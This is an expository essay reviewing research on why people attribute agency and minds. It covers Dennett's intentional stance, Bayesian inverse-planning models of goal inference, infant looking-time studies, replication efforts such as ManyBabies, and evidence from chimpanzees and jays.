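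To deal with this, the last two experiments used descriptions of job candidates preparing for an exam on one of two topics, algorithms or cryptography. A candidate who did no special study had a 30 per cent chance of passing. Three days divided between the topics raised this to 50 per cent whichever topic came up. Three days on a single topic raised it to 70 per cent if that topic came up and left it at 30 per cent if it didn't. If the topics are equally likely, both plans give a 50 per cent chance overall. Other candidates studied for five days and had correspondingly better chances.

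A computer picked cryptography. Twenty students then rated successful candidates who had studied both topics as more responsible for passing than those who had studied only cryptography, by 69.8 to 52.8 out of 100. In the final experiment, 30 students rated responsibility and another 30 rated how far the candidate's studying had caused the result. The robust plan again received higher responsibility ratings, but its average causal rating was lower, at 63.6 against 76.4.

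Grinfeld and colleagues attribute the reversal to a difference in viewpoint. People judge responsibility by what the candidate could know beforehand, and causal strength by what happened. Because cryptography was on the exam, studying only that for three days raised the chance of passing by 40 percentage points, while dividing the time raised it by only 20.

This fits poorly with the hypothesis that people stop at agents because agents are robust causes. A robust cause is most useful to someone who doesn't know the background, or who wants to know what would happen next time. When people explain a past event and already know the circumstances, they may find a fragile cause stronger. The results for responsibility concern passing exams and scoring goals, so they are at least not about blame. But nobody in these experiments had to choose where in a causal chain to stop.

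Robustness alone cannot explain how students judged failures. They rated candidates who had studied both topics as less responsible for failing than candidates who had prepared only for the wrong one (46.9 versus 67.2), even though dividing the time made the chance of failure just as steady across topics as the chance of success. Grinfeld and colleagues suggest that people consider how robustly an action serves its goal, and concede that some students may have taken studying both topics as a sign of a more effective candidate.

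### Rivers, bunglers and manipulators

If robustness makes a stopping point useful, some things that are not agents should also be useful stopping points. Usher describes a tornado as a more or less stable attractor, with robust effects for as long as it lasts. Small differences in the air beforehand can determine whether one forms. A tornado shares both features with a decision, and people are content to say that a tornado destroyed the barn. But a tornado that misses a barn doesn't change course to hit it, as an agent trying to destroy the barn could.

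A river seems closer to Romeo, since if a landslide blocks the channel, the water rises behind it, runs round it and still reaches the sea. Unlike Romeo, the water never goes uphill to get to the other side, and in a basin with no outlet it stays where it is. A river is also a poor place to stop an explanation. If a factory tips dye into the river, the dye reaches the sea under almost any conditions, so we can trace the explanation back to the factory without making it less robust.

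A thermostat has the feedback that a river lacks. But we can usually trace the room's temperature further back, to the person who set the dial, because her choice controls it just as robustly. If a falling book knocked the dial instead, nobody chose the new setting, so the setting itself is the earliest robust cause. Usher's extra conditions rule out holding the thermostat responsible, but they give no reason not to end a causal explanation with it.

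People also prefer stable causes when the causes are not agents. Grinfeld and colleagues describe other psychologists' work on invented lizard-like animals that got sore antennae after eating a certain plant. People were less willing to say that the plant caused the soreness if its effect varied with the kind of water the animals drank, even though its average effect was the same.

Bungling agents raise the opposite problem, because they have intentions without robustness. If Ruth knew of only one bridge and went home when she found it closed, her chance of arriving would be 0.6, no better than the tram's. Similarly, a novice at darts might want to hit a difficult target and do so by pure luck. *A simple definition of ‘intentionally’* (Quillien and German, 2021) cites earlier findings that people do not regard such a hit as intentional. Quillien and German propose that people call an outcome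 intentional to the extent that it depended, in the usual way, on how much the agent wanted it.

The words "in the usual way" are needed to rule out cases like their example of a king whose advisers learn from a brain sensor that he would favour a bridge and build it without asking him. The bridge depends on what the king wants, and determined advisers might get it built despite any setback. But the king made no decision, so it would be odd to say that he built the bridge intentionally. Usher avoids that conclusion by measuring robustness from the intention onwards.

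His account implies that an incompetent agent's intention is a worse place for an explanation to stop than a competent agent's. If people stopped just as readily at an incompetent arsonist as at a competent one, robustness would not be why they stop at agents.

Manipulators fit the account best. Suppose somebody manipulates Ruth, rather than making a chance remark, and raises the probability that she decides to go from 0.08 to 0.98. Her chance of arriving then rises from about 0.075 to 0.917. Most of the robustness remains when we trace the explanation back past her decision, so the manipulator becomes a good place to stop. This matches how people look past a drugged killer to whoever drugged him.

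The philosopher Alfred Mele's story of the goddess Diana is less clear. Diana knows the whole state of a deterministic universe, so she can calculate that a zygote she makes will become a man who performs a certain act, such as stealing a wallet, thirty years later. Usher denies that she controls the theft robustly, because if it had unexpectedly rained that day, she could have done nothing to make the theft happen. He contrasts her with neuroscientists who influence a man's reasoning by radio and can step in whenever needed. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias, who hold a similar theory, assume that Diana could ensure the theft in a wide range of circumstances, and conclude that she is its source. The disagreement may be about how much power Diana has in the story.

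### When stopping pays

In a single case, an agent can be a very good place for an explanation to stop. If someone wants to keep Ruth from arriving, it helps to think about her intention, because a change of mind would be enough by itself, while closing one bridge would barely help.

An agent can be a bad place to stop for anyone concerned with many cases. If a million people were in Ruth's position, the remark that made so little difference to her would produce about 18,700 extra arrivals. If the arrivals were burglaries, preventing the remark would reduce them by a fifth. A detective can therefore reasonably stop at the burglar while a city council looks for earlier causes.

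The calculation also uses very little of what people attribute to one another. It assumes that Ruth has a goal and tries another bridge when one is closed, but the result would be the same if she felt nothing. So even if the calculation supports treating things as agents, it is no evidence that they have experiences.

Robustness could make it useful to stop an explanation at an agent, but this is not evidence that people first attributed minds for that reason rather than to anticipate rivals and prey.

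## How beliefs and goals predict behaviour

If people first attributed minds to rivals and prey in order to anticipate them, they were using intentional explanation to predict what a creature would do next from what it wanted and thought. How useful this is depends on what beliefs and goals add to a prediction that physics, or knowledge of how a thing works, could not supply as easily.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

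*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for prediction, called stances. Someone who takes the physical stance finds out what a thing is made of and what is acting on it, then applies the laws of physics. A cook does this when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery inside. But predicting what the clock will do when full of liquid helium requires the physical stance, because the design is no guide in that case.

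To take the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent and works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose. One then predicts that it will do whatever would further those desires if those beliefs were true.

Suppose a chess computer could take its opponent's knight, but would lose a rook a few moves later if it did. Predicting its move from the physical stance means tracing currents through an enormous number of transistors. Predicting it from the design stance means obtaining the program and working through its calculations. A good player taking the intentional stance assumes the computer knows the position, can see the trap and wants to win, so she predicts it will leave the knight alone. This takes her a few seconds, and she would make the same prediction for a machine with different circuits or for a human player.

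The intentional stance often fails to predict a chess player's exact move. But Dennett points out that only about half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position have any merit, so the stance still rules out most of the legal moves.

Without further rules, a predictor could attribute any beliefs she liked. Dennett's main rule is to attribute to a system belief in all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as a hallucination that makes a man think there is a snake on the barstool. The predictor then attributes desires, starting with basic ones such as survival, food and the absence of pain. Dennett remarks that citing one of these usually puts an end to asking "Why?", since nobody needs a further reason for wanting to avoid pain. Explanations by reasons therefore have stopping points, as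 causal explanations do. Learning that the driver braked to avoid hurting a child explains her purpose but leaves open what caused her to care.

One could also predict a lectern's behaviour this way, by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that it will not move. Dennett dismisses the case because everyone already knew that the lectern would stay put and chose the belief and desire to fit, whereas the chess player did not know the computer's move in advance.

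In an example from Dennett, Mrs Gardner answers the telephone, learns that the caller is bringing the boss home to dinner within the hour, and asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will soon pull up with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. Dennett imagines a Martian who predicts the same thing from physics alone. The Martian has to calculate every turn and touch of the brakes, and the eavesdropper's success looks like magic to him.

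### A scientist with no idea of minds

In 2020 the journal *Minds and Machines* published a thought experiment about an "ultra-scientist" who reasons well about physical objects but has no concept of a belief or a goal. The question is whether physical reasoning alone would give her grounds to invent similar concepts.

The ultra-scientist's handicap is clearest in the Sally–Anne test, which psychologists give to young children. A doll called Sally puts a marble in a box and leaves, and another doll, Anne, moves it to a second box. Children have to say where Sally will look when she comes back. Many young children point to the box where the marble is now, though Sally has no way of knowing it has moved. The ultra-scientist can't answer the question, because she doesn't understand "look for". If someone asks her instead which box the Sally object will move towards, she replies that she hasn't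 observed it enough to know.

She then studies a blob about a centimetre across. In each trial, a machine releases a ball at the top of a rugged slope, and within five seconds the ball drops out of one of two chutes 10 cm apart. The blob always starts from the same place on the floor below. In more than 90 per cent of trials it is directly under the ball's chute within five seconds, and it never exceeds a certain speed. She has no record of the routes it takes. A line divides the floor between the chutes, and she wants to predict which side of the line the blob will be on after three seconds.

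She can do this by temporal interpolation, the thought experiment's name for filling in the middle of a process from its beginning and its expected end. Suppose that the line is 5 cm from each chute and that the blob's top speed is 2 cm per second. If the blob is going to be under the left-hand chute at five seconds, it can be at most 4 cm from there at three seconds, so it must already be on the left. With a top speed of 3 cm per second, it could still be 6 cm away, and the inference would fail.

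The prediction is useful even though neither the ball nor the blob is perfectly reliable. Suppose that half the release settings normally send the ball left and half send it right, that the ball takes the expected chute 99 per cent of the time, and that the blob ends up under the ball's chute 90 per cent of the time. The blob then goes to the wrong side for the settings in at most 11 per cent of trials. Even if all those failures happened with left-hand settings, which make up half the trials, they would affect at most 22 per cent of that half, so the blob goes left in at least 78 per cent of trials with left-hand settings.

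The place under the ball's chute now works much like a goal in her reasoning. The release settings also predict where the blob will go, but the slope is so uneven that the settings that send the ball left form a long list with no visible pattern. She has a reason to say "It ends up where the ball comes out" instead, because it is far shorter. If the ball simply went left when the machine released it to the left, she could predict the blob's movement from the release and would not need to mention where it ends up.

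Interpolation alone is weak evidence of a goal. Anyone who knows that a rock will end up at the bottom of a slope can predict that it will cross a line halfway down, and Dennett's Martian, who only calculates forwards, would find that prediction just as magical. The scientist can't yet rule out that something like magnetism pulls the blob towards the ball. Someone who reasoned this way about Sally would also get the test wrong, because if she usually ends up holding her marble, they would predict that she goes to the box where it now is.

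The scientist can account for false belief by considering what could affect the blob. The slope is inside a lead-lined box that closes shortly after the ball's release, and the whole apparatus hangs in a vacuum. Once the box has closed, she switches on a magnetic field inside it that diverts the ball from the first chute to the second. The blob's movements depend only on its own state and on whatever reaches it from outside, and no effect of the field can reach it in the first three seconds. It must therefore move towards the first chute, as it would have without the field, even though her past results suggest that it should end up under the second, where the ball will come out. She predicts that the blob will go the wrong way, and the thought experiment stipulates that it does.

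To make this prediction, she has to imagine that the ball is still heading for the first chute, although it isn't. The blob does what would put it under the ball if that were true. If we call the imagined situation the blob's belief, and being under the ball its goal, we get the everyday rule that agents do what would achieve their goals if their beliefs were true. The same reasoning correctly predicts what Sally will do, because she has no information that the marble was moved.

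So a predictor who started with no disposition to see minds could still have good reason to make predictions as if there were beliefs and goals. The argument's conditions are sufficient for this, but there may be simpler ones. The argument also does not show whether the blob believes anything.

### From steps back to goals

The ultra-scientist learned the blob's usual destination from many trials. People often have to infer a stranger's goal from a few seconds of movement, and only then can they predict what she will do next. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, propose that people do this by running a model of planning in reverse. A planner goes from a goal to the actions that would achieve it efficiently. An observer assumes that the agent has planned like this, allows for some error, and asks which goal would make the observed actions likely.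 Bayes' rule gives the answer:

P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is how likely each goal was before the agent moved.

Suppose a woman leaves a station and is equally likely to be going to a bakery or a bank. Each step she takes can be in the bakery's direction or the bank's. If she wants the bakery, each step has a probability of 0.7 of being towards it, since she may dodge a puddle or hesitate. If she wants the bank, the probability is only 0.3. She takes three steps towards the bakery, so

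P(bakery | three steps) = (0.5 × 0.7³) / (0.5 × 0.7³ + 0.5 × 0.3³) = 0.343 / 0.370 ≈ 0.93.

The figure was 0.70 after one step and 0.84 after two. Based on this inference, the probability that her fourth step will be towards the bakery is 0.93 × 0.7 + 0.07 × 0.3, or about 0.67, compared with 0.5 before she set off.

The result depends as much on the starting probabilities as on the steps. If only one person in ten who leaves the station at that hour goes to the bakery, the same three steps raise the probability from 0.10 to just 0.59. It also depends on the assumed efficiency. For a wanderer whose steps have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, three steps raise the probability from 0.5 to only 0.65.

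### Do people reason this way?

Baker and colleagues tested the proposal with animations of a dot moving through a simple maze. They told participants that the dot belonged to an intelligent alien species, so the experiments did not test how people decide that something is an agent. In the first experiment, 16 people watched a path unfold and judged which of three marked goals the alien was heading for. In the second, another 16 saw a whole path and judged what the goal had been at an earlier moment. In the third, 23 people saw one or more complete paths and predicted which of two routes the alien would take from a new starting point.

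Three of the models they compared assume that the alien takes an efficient path to its goal, and differ in the kinds of goal they allow. The fourth assumes only that the alien wants whatever it last moved towards. The table gives each model's correlation with people's average judgements, where 1 is a perfect match.

| What the model assumes | Goal as the path unfolds | Goal at an earlier moment | Route from a new start |
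|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A final goal, possibly with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best planning model ranked first in every experiment, but the simple rule did almost as well in the first two. The high correlations in those two experiments are therefore weak evidence that people reason about plans. The third experiment separates the models much more clearly, because an alien's last movement is a poor guide to the route it would take from somewhere else.

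Some individual cases are also hard to explain without planning. When the alien went around a wall that had a gap in it, people thought it less likely to be heading for a goal it could have reached sooner through the gap. The same steps didn't count against that goal when the wall was solid. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) states that an action is informative only in comparison with what the agent could have done and didn't.

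No single model best matched people's judgements in all three experiments. To check that they were not just choosing a model to suit each set of results, Baker and colleagues tested which model best explained the aliens' paths, without using participants' judgements. In each experiment, the model that best explained the paths also best matched the judgements. People may choose the kind of goal to attribute in the same way that they choose a particular goal.

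In the mazes, the aliens could see everything, so the models did not have to include beliefs. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) added beliefs. In one animation, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it to look behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. People infer that he most wanted Mexican food and had thought the Mexican truck would be behind the building. The Mexican truck never appears, so the trucks that are present cannot explain his detour on their own.

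Across 73 such scenarios, the model's correlation with the judgements of 16 people was 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. A version that assumed the student always knows where the trucks are had a correlation of 0.72 for desires and almost no correlation for beliefs (−0.02). A rule based only on his movements did about as well as the full model on beliefs (0.77) but much worse on desires (0.62). In a second experiment, people inferred where three hidden food carts stood from someone's route. The full model's correlation with their judgements was 0.91, compared with 0.61 for the movement-based rule, even though the rule had 48 weights adjusted to fit the data.

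More recent work deals with agents that have bodies. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026) built a model that includes limbs, objects and gravity. It can identify plans such as picking up one block so that the blocks resting on it fall into place. It matched people's judgements better than simple rules of thumb, a standard robot planner without the physics, and OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.0.

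All these correlations measure agreement with observers. The experimenters drew the paths of the aliens and the student, so there was no real goal against which to check people's answers. The results are good evidence that people attribute goals by assuming that agents act efficiently, an assumption even infants seem to make. They don't show how often the resulting predictions come true. The best evidence on that question is still everyday experience, such as dinner guests bringing wine as predicted.

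### What an intentional explanation groups together

Even accurate predictions might not justify talk of beliefs and goals if a better-informed observer could do without such talk. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) asks why anyone should explain an animal's behaviour by its thoughts and wants when chemical explanations are deeper and more precise. One possible answer is that we don't know the chemistry, but if that were the only reason, intentional explanation would be a stopgap. Bennett prefers an answer that would hold even for someone who knew the chemistry of every movement.

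His unity condition allows intentional concepts only where they bring together episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. He imagines a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. The same kind of stimulus always produces the same kind of movement, so saying that the creature wants food adds nothing. Another animal stalks, digs, climbs or waits, depending on what it sees, hears or smells. The only reason to group these episodes is that in each one the animal could do something to get food, and what it does tends to get it. Someone who groups them this way can predict that the animal will go after a rabbit "somehow", without knowing how.

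Animals also make mistakes, so Bennett widens the condition to include circumstances that seem to the animal like ones in which it could get food. An animal that pounces on a rustling leaf can then count as hunting.

The condition also helps decide which belief or desire to attribute. A monkey that gives an alarm call might want its companions to think that a leopard is near, or it might only want them to climb a tree. If it also calls when they could use the news of a leopard in some other way, that would be evidence for the first desire. If it calls only when they will climb, the simpler desire is enough to explain the calls.

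A thermostat fails Bennett's test because a single mechanism explains everything it does. Dennett, who is willing to take the intentional stance towards it, imagines improving it so that it can see people shivering, understand a remark about the cold, infer that Winnipeg in December is chilly, and shop around for fuel. He wants to explain what would make its states about heat. The additions would also bring it closer to passing Bennett's test, because the belief that the room is cold would then connect varied evidence with varied responses. Bennett accepts that this makes the justification for intentional explanation a matter of degree. The ultra-scientist's blob is somewhere in between, because the release settings that send the blob left share only where the ball comes out, but the blob only ever moves to one of two places.

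### Where the predictions fail

The intentional stance assumes that the agent is rational, but people are rational only up to a point. Dennett describes a man who called a biologist from a bar to settle a bet about whether rabbits are birds. When told they aren't, he said "Damn!" and hung up. It is hard to say what he had believed. Dennett concedes that when people contradict or deceive themselves, the method yields no clear answer about what they think, and so no clear prediction of what they will do.

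Formal models also have difficulty with irrational behaviour. In the food-truck study, Baker and colleagues produced 78 scenarios but analysed only 73, because the student's behaviour in the other five made no sense for a rational agent. The reported correlations therefore cover only the kind of behaviour the model assumes. A model can also treat irrational behaviour as error. The model with one fixed goal, for example, had to treat an alien's detours this way. But the more error a model allows, the less evidence each step provides about the goal.

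Explanations by goals can also explain too much, because any path looks rational if one supposes enough intermediate goals. If a commuter strays from his usual route on Monday and again on Thursday, supposing an errand each time fits both journeys exactly but doesn't help predict Friday's. Baker and colleagues guard against this by giving complicated goals a lower starting probability, so that one small detour is not enough to suggest an errand. An errand becomes much more credible if the commuter passes the same corner whether he starts from work or from the dentist, which is again evidence from equifinality.

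In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) attribute to a system a goal and beliefs about its surroundings. They call the attribution permissible if the system acts in the way most likely to reach the goal given those beliefs. They prove that every system has at least one permissible attribution, so a good fit means little by itself. For any deterministic behaviour, some attribution even makes that behaviour the only best choice, because the system is taken to believe that it will lose all chance of success unless it does exactly what it in fact does. As with Dennett's lectern, such an attribution doesn't help predict behaviour, since nobody could write down the belief without already knowing the behaviour. McGregor and colleagues don't yet have a measure of which attributions are better, but they suspect that one will have to account for limits on a system's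 memory and reasoning.

More than one plausible combination of beliefs and goals can fit the same behaviour. A woman who walks up to a closed bakery may want bread and think the bakery is open, or she may know it is closed and be meeting a friend outside. Both explanations fit her walk, but they predict different reactions when she sees the sign on the door.

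## How agency detection develops and how it evolved

The people who judged where aliens were heading in a maze knew from the experimenters that they were watching agents. *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (Heider and Simmel, 1944) looked at what people see when nobody tells them this. Heider and Simmel showed 34 women students a film of about 90 seconds in which two triangles and a circle move around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. When asked to write down what happened, only one student described it almost entirely in geometrical terms. Nearly all the others saw people, though two saw birds, according to Scientific American's *Animating Anthropomorphism*.

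Heider and Simmel told a second group to treat the movements as people's actions, and asked what the shapes were like. UC San Diego's *Heider-Simmel Response Explorer* lists the answers. Almost all viewers (97 per cent) described the large triangle as aggressive or a bully, and 75 per cent described the circle as timid or frightened. They agreed less about the small triangle, which 47 per cent found heroic and 36 per cent found sly. But these viewers had been told to see the shapes as people, so the first group's responses are better evidence of agency detection.

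### Cues in the motion

The film contains most of the cues that make something look like an agent. The shapes start moving by themselves, chase each other, respond to what the others do, and move fairly directly toward their apparent goals. Because these cues appear together, researchers can't tell from the film which ones matter.

Experiments on chasing can vary one cue at a time. In *The psychophysics of chasing*, Gao, Newman and Scholl (2009) used displays in which one shape, the "wolf", pursues another, the "sheep", and varied how far the wolf strayed from heading straight for the sheep. According to Yale Scientific, a wolf that hardly strays is easy to spot and avoid, while one that strays a lot is hard to spot but unlikely to catch the sheep. The most dangerous wolf is in between, because viewers struggle to pick it out even though it is still gradually closing in.

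The impression also weakens if a shape faces the wrong way. When Gao and Scholl used arrowheads, people escaped the wolf more easily if the arrowheads pointed the way the arrowheads were moving than if they pointed sideways or at random. In another experiment, whose abstract appears in Bownds (2010), *wolfpack effect*, darts moved at random but always pointed at a disc, and viewers still saw them as a pack hunting it. People who steered a disc through the display avoided these darts, and the darts made it harder to detect a real pursuit.

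Van Buren, Gao and Scholl (2016), in *The 'Units' of Perceived Animacy*, tested whether being a separate object also affects how alive something looks, since people rarely see a living thing attached to a larger lifeless one. They compared free-moving discs with discs joined to something else and concluded that people detect chasing between whole objects.

### Is it a mistake to see an agent in a film?

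Students' descriptions of Heider and Simmel's film do not necessarily show that people see agents where there are none. The students were asked to describe the film, and someone can write that a triangle bullied a circle without believing that the triangle has a mind, just as someone can retell a fable without believing that foxes talk. Heider and Simmel also chose how the shapes moved, so a story about a fight may be a good description of what they put on the screen. A viewer would be mistaken only if they thought the triangle itself had goals.

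People who pick out the wolf in the chasing displays are right. The program that moves the wolf keeps correcting its course as the sheep moves, which makes it a very simple agent, like a thermostat.

The darts are a clearer case of error, because they are not approaching the disc. Viewers are still detecting something real, since the darts keep turning to face the disc, and in animals, facing something and approaching it often go together. People can make this perceptual error without believing it. A person can know that a computer moves the darts at random and still steer away from them.

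### The needless detour

Infants cannot describe what they see, so psychologists measure how long they look at it. In *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, Csibra and Gergely (1998) summarise their experiments with infants aged 9 and 12 months. The infants watched a small circle repeatedly jump over a rectangle to reach a large circle. The experimenters then removed the rectangle. In some trials the small circle still jumped, and in others it went straight across. The infants looked longer at the jump, which they had already seen many times, although novelty alone would predict longer looking at the straight path.

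Csibra and Gergely propose that infants take a "teleological stance". They relate an action to a goal and to the physical constraints on reaching it, and expect the action to be the most efficient one available. For example, a jump makes sense when there is something to jump over. An adult might add that the circle *wants* to reach the other one and *thinks* the rectangle is solid, but an infant does not need these additions, because the actual obstacle and end point are enough.

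Csibra and Gergely illustrate the difference with two answers to the question of why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" explains the crossing by an outcome that follows it. "It wanted to be on the other side" explains it by a state of the chicken that came before. If infants explain actions only in the first way, they are not yet tracing causes, so they cannot be stopping at an agent. The stopping-point hypothesis applies only once a child treats the goal as a state inside the agent that causes the action.

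According to Csibra and Gergely, children start using imagined situations to explain actions because this extends a method that already works. They compare it to the introduction of imaginary numbers, which allowed mathematicians to take the square root of any real number. Imagined situations let a child make sense of someone who acts on a false belief or is only pretending. When beliefs match reality, the child can keep using the simpler method.

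Infants don't apply the stance to everything that moves. *Motion, identity and the bias toward agency* (Fields, 2014) reviews an experiment in which infants of six and a half months looked longer at a needless detour by a person or a robot with a human-like face, but not by a plain box. In a later experiment, a detour by the box also surprised infants if they had first seen it get round an obstacle by two equally short routes, which suggests that evidence of equifinality (reaching the same goal in different ways) could substitute for a human-like face.

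Self-started motion seems to be a weaker cue. Malle (2005) writes in *Folk theory of mind* that people class self-propelled objects as agents, but according to Fields, 18-month-old infants still don't class something as an agent just because it moves by itself.

A rival account holds that infants understand goals through their own experience of acting. Fields describes three-month-olds given sticky mittens that let them "grasp" objects before they normally could. Only infants who had practised with the mittens could imitate an adult's grasp. *The Relation Between Goal‐Predictive Gaze Behavior and Imitation* reports that recent theories allow for both explanations. But experience of grasping can hardly explain what infants expect of a jumping circle.

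### Tracking beliefs without the idea of a belief

If children take account of goals first, the next question is when they begin to take account of beliefs. Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, argue that one can track a thing without having any concept of it. Their example is Sinéad, who has never heard of toxins but avoids most poisonous food by representing its odour and refusing whatever smells foul. They ask whether someone could likewise track beliefs by representing something else that tends to accompany them.

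A child who remembers only where each person last saw each object can predict that Sally will go to the box where she left her marble, without thinking of Sally as having a belief that could be true or false. This method works for mistakes about where things are, but not for mistakes about identity, such as not realising that Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde are the same man. Butterfill and Apperly's minimal theory of mind is a system of this kind. It represents simple relations between agents and things, which match beliefs closely enough to be useful within limits.

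Evidence from adults is one motivation for the theory. In one experiment, adults took longer to say where a ball was if an onlooker had a false belief about it, even though the onlooker was irrelevant to the task. This suggests they tracked the belief automatically. In other experiments, people needed extra time to answer an unexpected question about what someone believed, as if they had not worked it out until asked. Adults may therefore have a fast, limited system and a slow, flexible one. Infants, who lack the language and self-control that seem to help older children reason about beliefs, might have only the fast one.

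Csibra and Gergely predicted that autistic children, who often have difficulty with tests of belief, would understand goals normally. This bears on whether tracking goals is separate from representing minds. In *Evidence of spontaneous mentalizing in children* (2025), 20 autistic children looked ahead as much as 34 neurotypical children did to the window someone was about to reach through, but the autistic children showed no sign of anticipating what she would do when she had a false belief. This fits the prediction, but a cue signalled each reach, so the children could have learned to look without understanding a goal. The neurotypical children also didn't reliably look to the right place when the person's belief was true.

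### How the infant findings have held up

The theories above rest on many small studies of infants, and attempts to repeat those studies have had mixed results. The findings about beliefs have replicated poorly. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) found that 18-month-olds had no clear expectation of what someone with a false belief would do. The researchers suggested that infants might track whether a person knows something, but not what a mistaken person thinks. Doerrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) gave 66 two-year-olds four different tests of belief understanding. Two of the tests failed to replicate earlier results, the other two gave limited support, and children's results on one test did not predict their results on another.

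Woo (2022) reported a positive result in *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*. The 118 toddlers tested, who were about 15 months old, preferred a character who tried to help someone get a toy, even if the character opened the wrong box because it didn't know the toy had moved.

ManyBabies, a consortium of laboratories that run the same infant study together, began with an easier question than false belief. *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025) includes the results, from 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults. In the animation, a bear chases a mouse through a tunnel with a box at each of its two exits. The mouse hides in one box and then moves to the other. The bear watches this move in one condition and is away in the other. The bear then enters the tunnel, and an eye-tracker records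 which exit viewers look at while the bear is out of sight. The table gives the estimated share of this looking that went to the exit nearest the mouse on the first test.

| Viewers | Bear saw where the mouse went | Bear did not see |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 58% | 38% |
| Toddlers | 56% | 66% |

Adults took account of what the bear knew, but toddlers looked towards the mouse in both conditions, and more so when the bear did not know where it was. This is hard to reconcile even with Powell and colleagues' modest suggestion that toddlers track knowledge and ignorance. The researchers suggest, among other explanations, that the toddlers may have missed what the bear could see, because they mostly watched the mouse as it changed boxes, while adults looked back and forth between mouse and bear. A possibility more generous to the toddlers is that they expected the mouse to give itself away so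 that the game could continue.

In earlier trials, where the mouse stayed in the first box, toddlers looked ahead to the exit the bear would use for about 62 per cent of the time. The researchers conclude that toddlers anticipate actions from goals. But a toddler who just looked towards the mouse would also have looked at that exit, so these trials support goal tracking less strongly than the needless detour does.

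Another ManyBabies study tested whether infants prefer helpful characters. PsyPost's *Are babies moral blank slates?* reports that in the original 2007 study, 88 per cent of ten-month-olds and every six-month-old reached for a character that had helped another up a hill over one that had pushed it down. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (2020), Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone followed detailed advice from one of the original researchers, but only 16 of their 32 infants chose the helper. The ManyBabies study, Lucca and colleagues' *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers* (2025), tested 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories and included 567 in the analysis. Of these, 49.34 per cent chose the helper, almost exactly the proportion expected by chance.

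The preference for helpers may still appear under other conditions. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) found one using a different scene and measuring looking instead of reaching. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) caution that a larger sample doesn't show whether a null result comes from the infants or from the method. A larger sample also can't establish what a long look means, since an infant may be surprised, interested or confused.

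### Apes and jays

Comparisons with other species can suggest how old these abilities are. Gibson (2026), in *Intention-Sensitivity in the Evolution of Moral Responsibility Judgment*, collects three experiments on whether chimpanzees distinguish deliberate from accidental acts. In the first, chimpanzees had learned that a mark on a box meant food inside. When an experimenter marked one box on purpose and another by accident, they tended to choose the one marked on purpose. In the second, they became less upset when a person dropped a grape he was offering than when he pulled it away. Gibson notes as a weakness that the two movements differed as well as the intentions. In the third, chimpanzees who had watched someone get a reward copied his intentional action but not his accidental one.

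Gibson infers that the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, about six million years ago, already distinguished agents from other things and intentional acts from accidents. The inference assumes that both species inherited these abilities rather than evolving them separately. There is also some evidence that apes anticipate how someone with a false belief will act, but it comes from the same kind of anticipatory-looking test that has proved unreliable with toddlers.

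Other evidence comes from competition over food. Butterfill and Apperly cite chimpanzees that approach food by routes a rival can't see, and scrub-jays that move their hidden food so that competitors no longer know where it is. Jays and apes are so distantly related that they probably evolved these skills independently. Researchers still disagree about whether these animals represent what others see and know or only how others behave.

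### Why the capacity might have evolved

According to Malle, considering mental states helps people make sense of past behaviour, influence present behaviour and predict future behaviour. An evolutionary account based only on prediction explains why people look for agents, but not why a causal explanation would end with an agent.

Predators and prey are the simplest case for explaining why agency detection evolved. An animal that can distinguish a snake from a stick, or tell whether a hyena has turned its head because it noticed something, is more likely to survive. This account predicts fast detection from movement alone, across many species, with a bias towards false alarms. The sensitivity of infants and adults to paths and pursuit fits it well. *Linking perceptual animacy to attention* reports a result that fits less well. In a crowded display, each additional object slowed people's search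 for a chase twice as much as it slowed their search for objects of the same colour. The chase didn't stand out immediately, as one might expect if agency detection were an alarm for predators, though animals rarely have to spot a predator among a dozen moving objects. In any case, the benefit comes from anticipating the hyena's next move, and treating the hyena's actions as having no earlier causes adds nothing to it.

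Competition within a group predicts a more specific ability to track what rivals can see and know. The chimpanzees and jays are good evidence for it. But a jay that hides its food again only has to anticipate a theft, not explain one that has already happened.

Cooperation and teaching are also reasons to care about the causes of action. Csibra and Gergely point out that someone who understands only goals and obstacles can change what another person does only by physical means, such as blocking her way. Someone who attributes beliefs and desires can inform, promise or plead. This account predicts that people use the ability when they communicate, and Butterfill and Apperly report that children in their second year point things out to others and tell an ignorant partner more than a knowledgeable one. Learners should also copy what a demonstrator does on purpose and ignore his slips, as the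 chimpanzees did, although this helps an onlooker even when nobody is teaching. The account supports ending an explanation at a mental state, because talking can change mental states, but it equally supports looking for the cause of that state when the aim is to find out who misinformed somebody.

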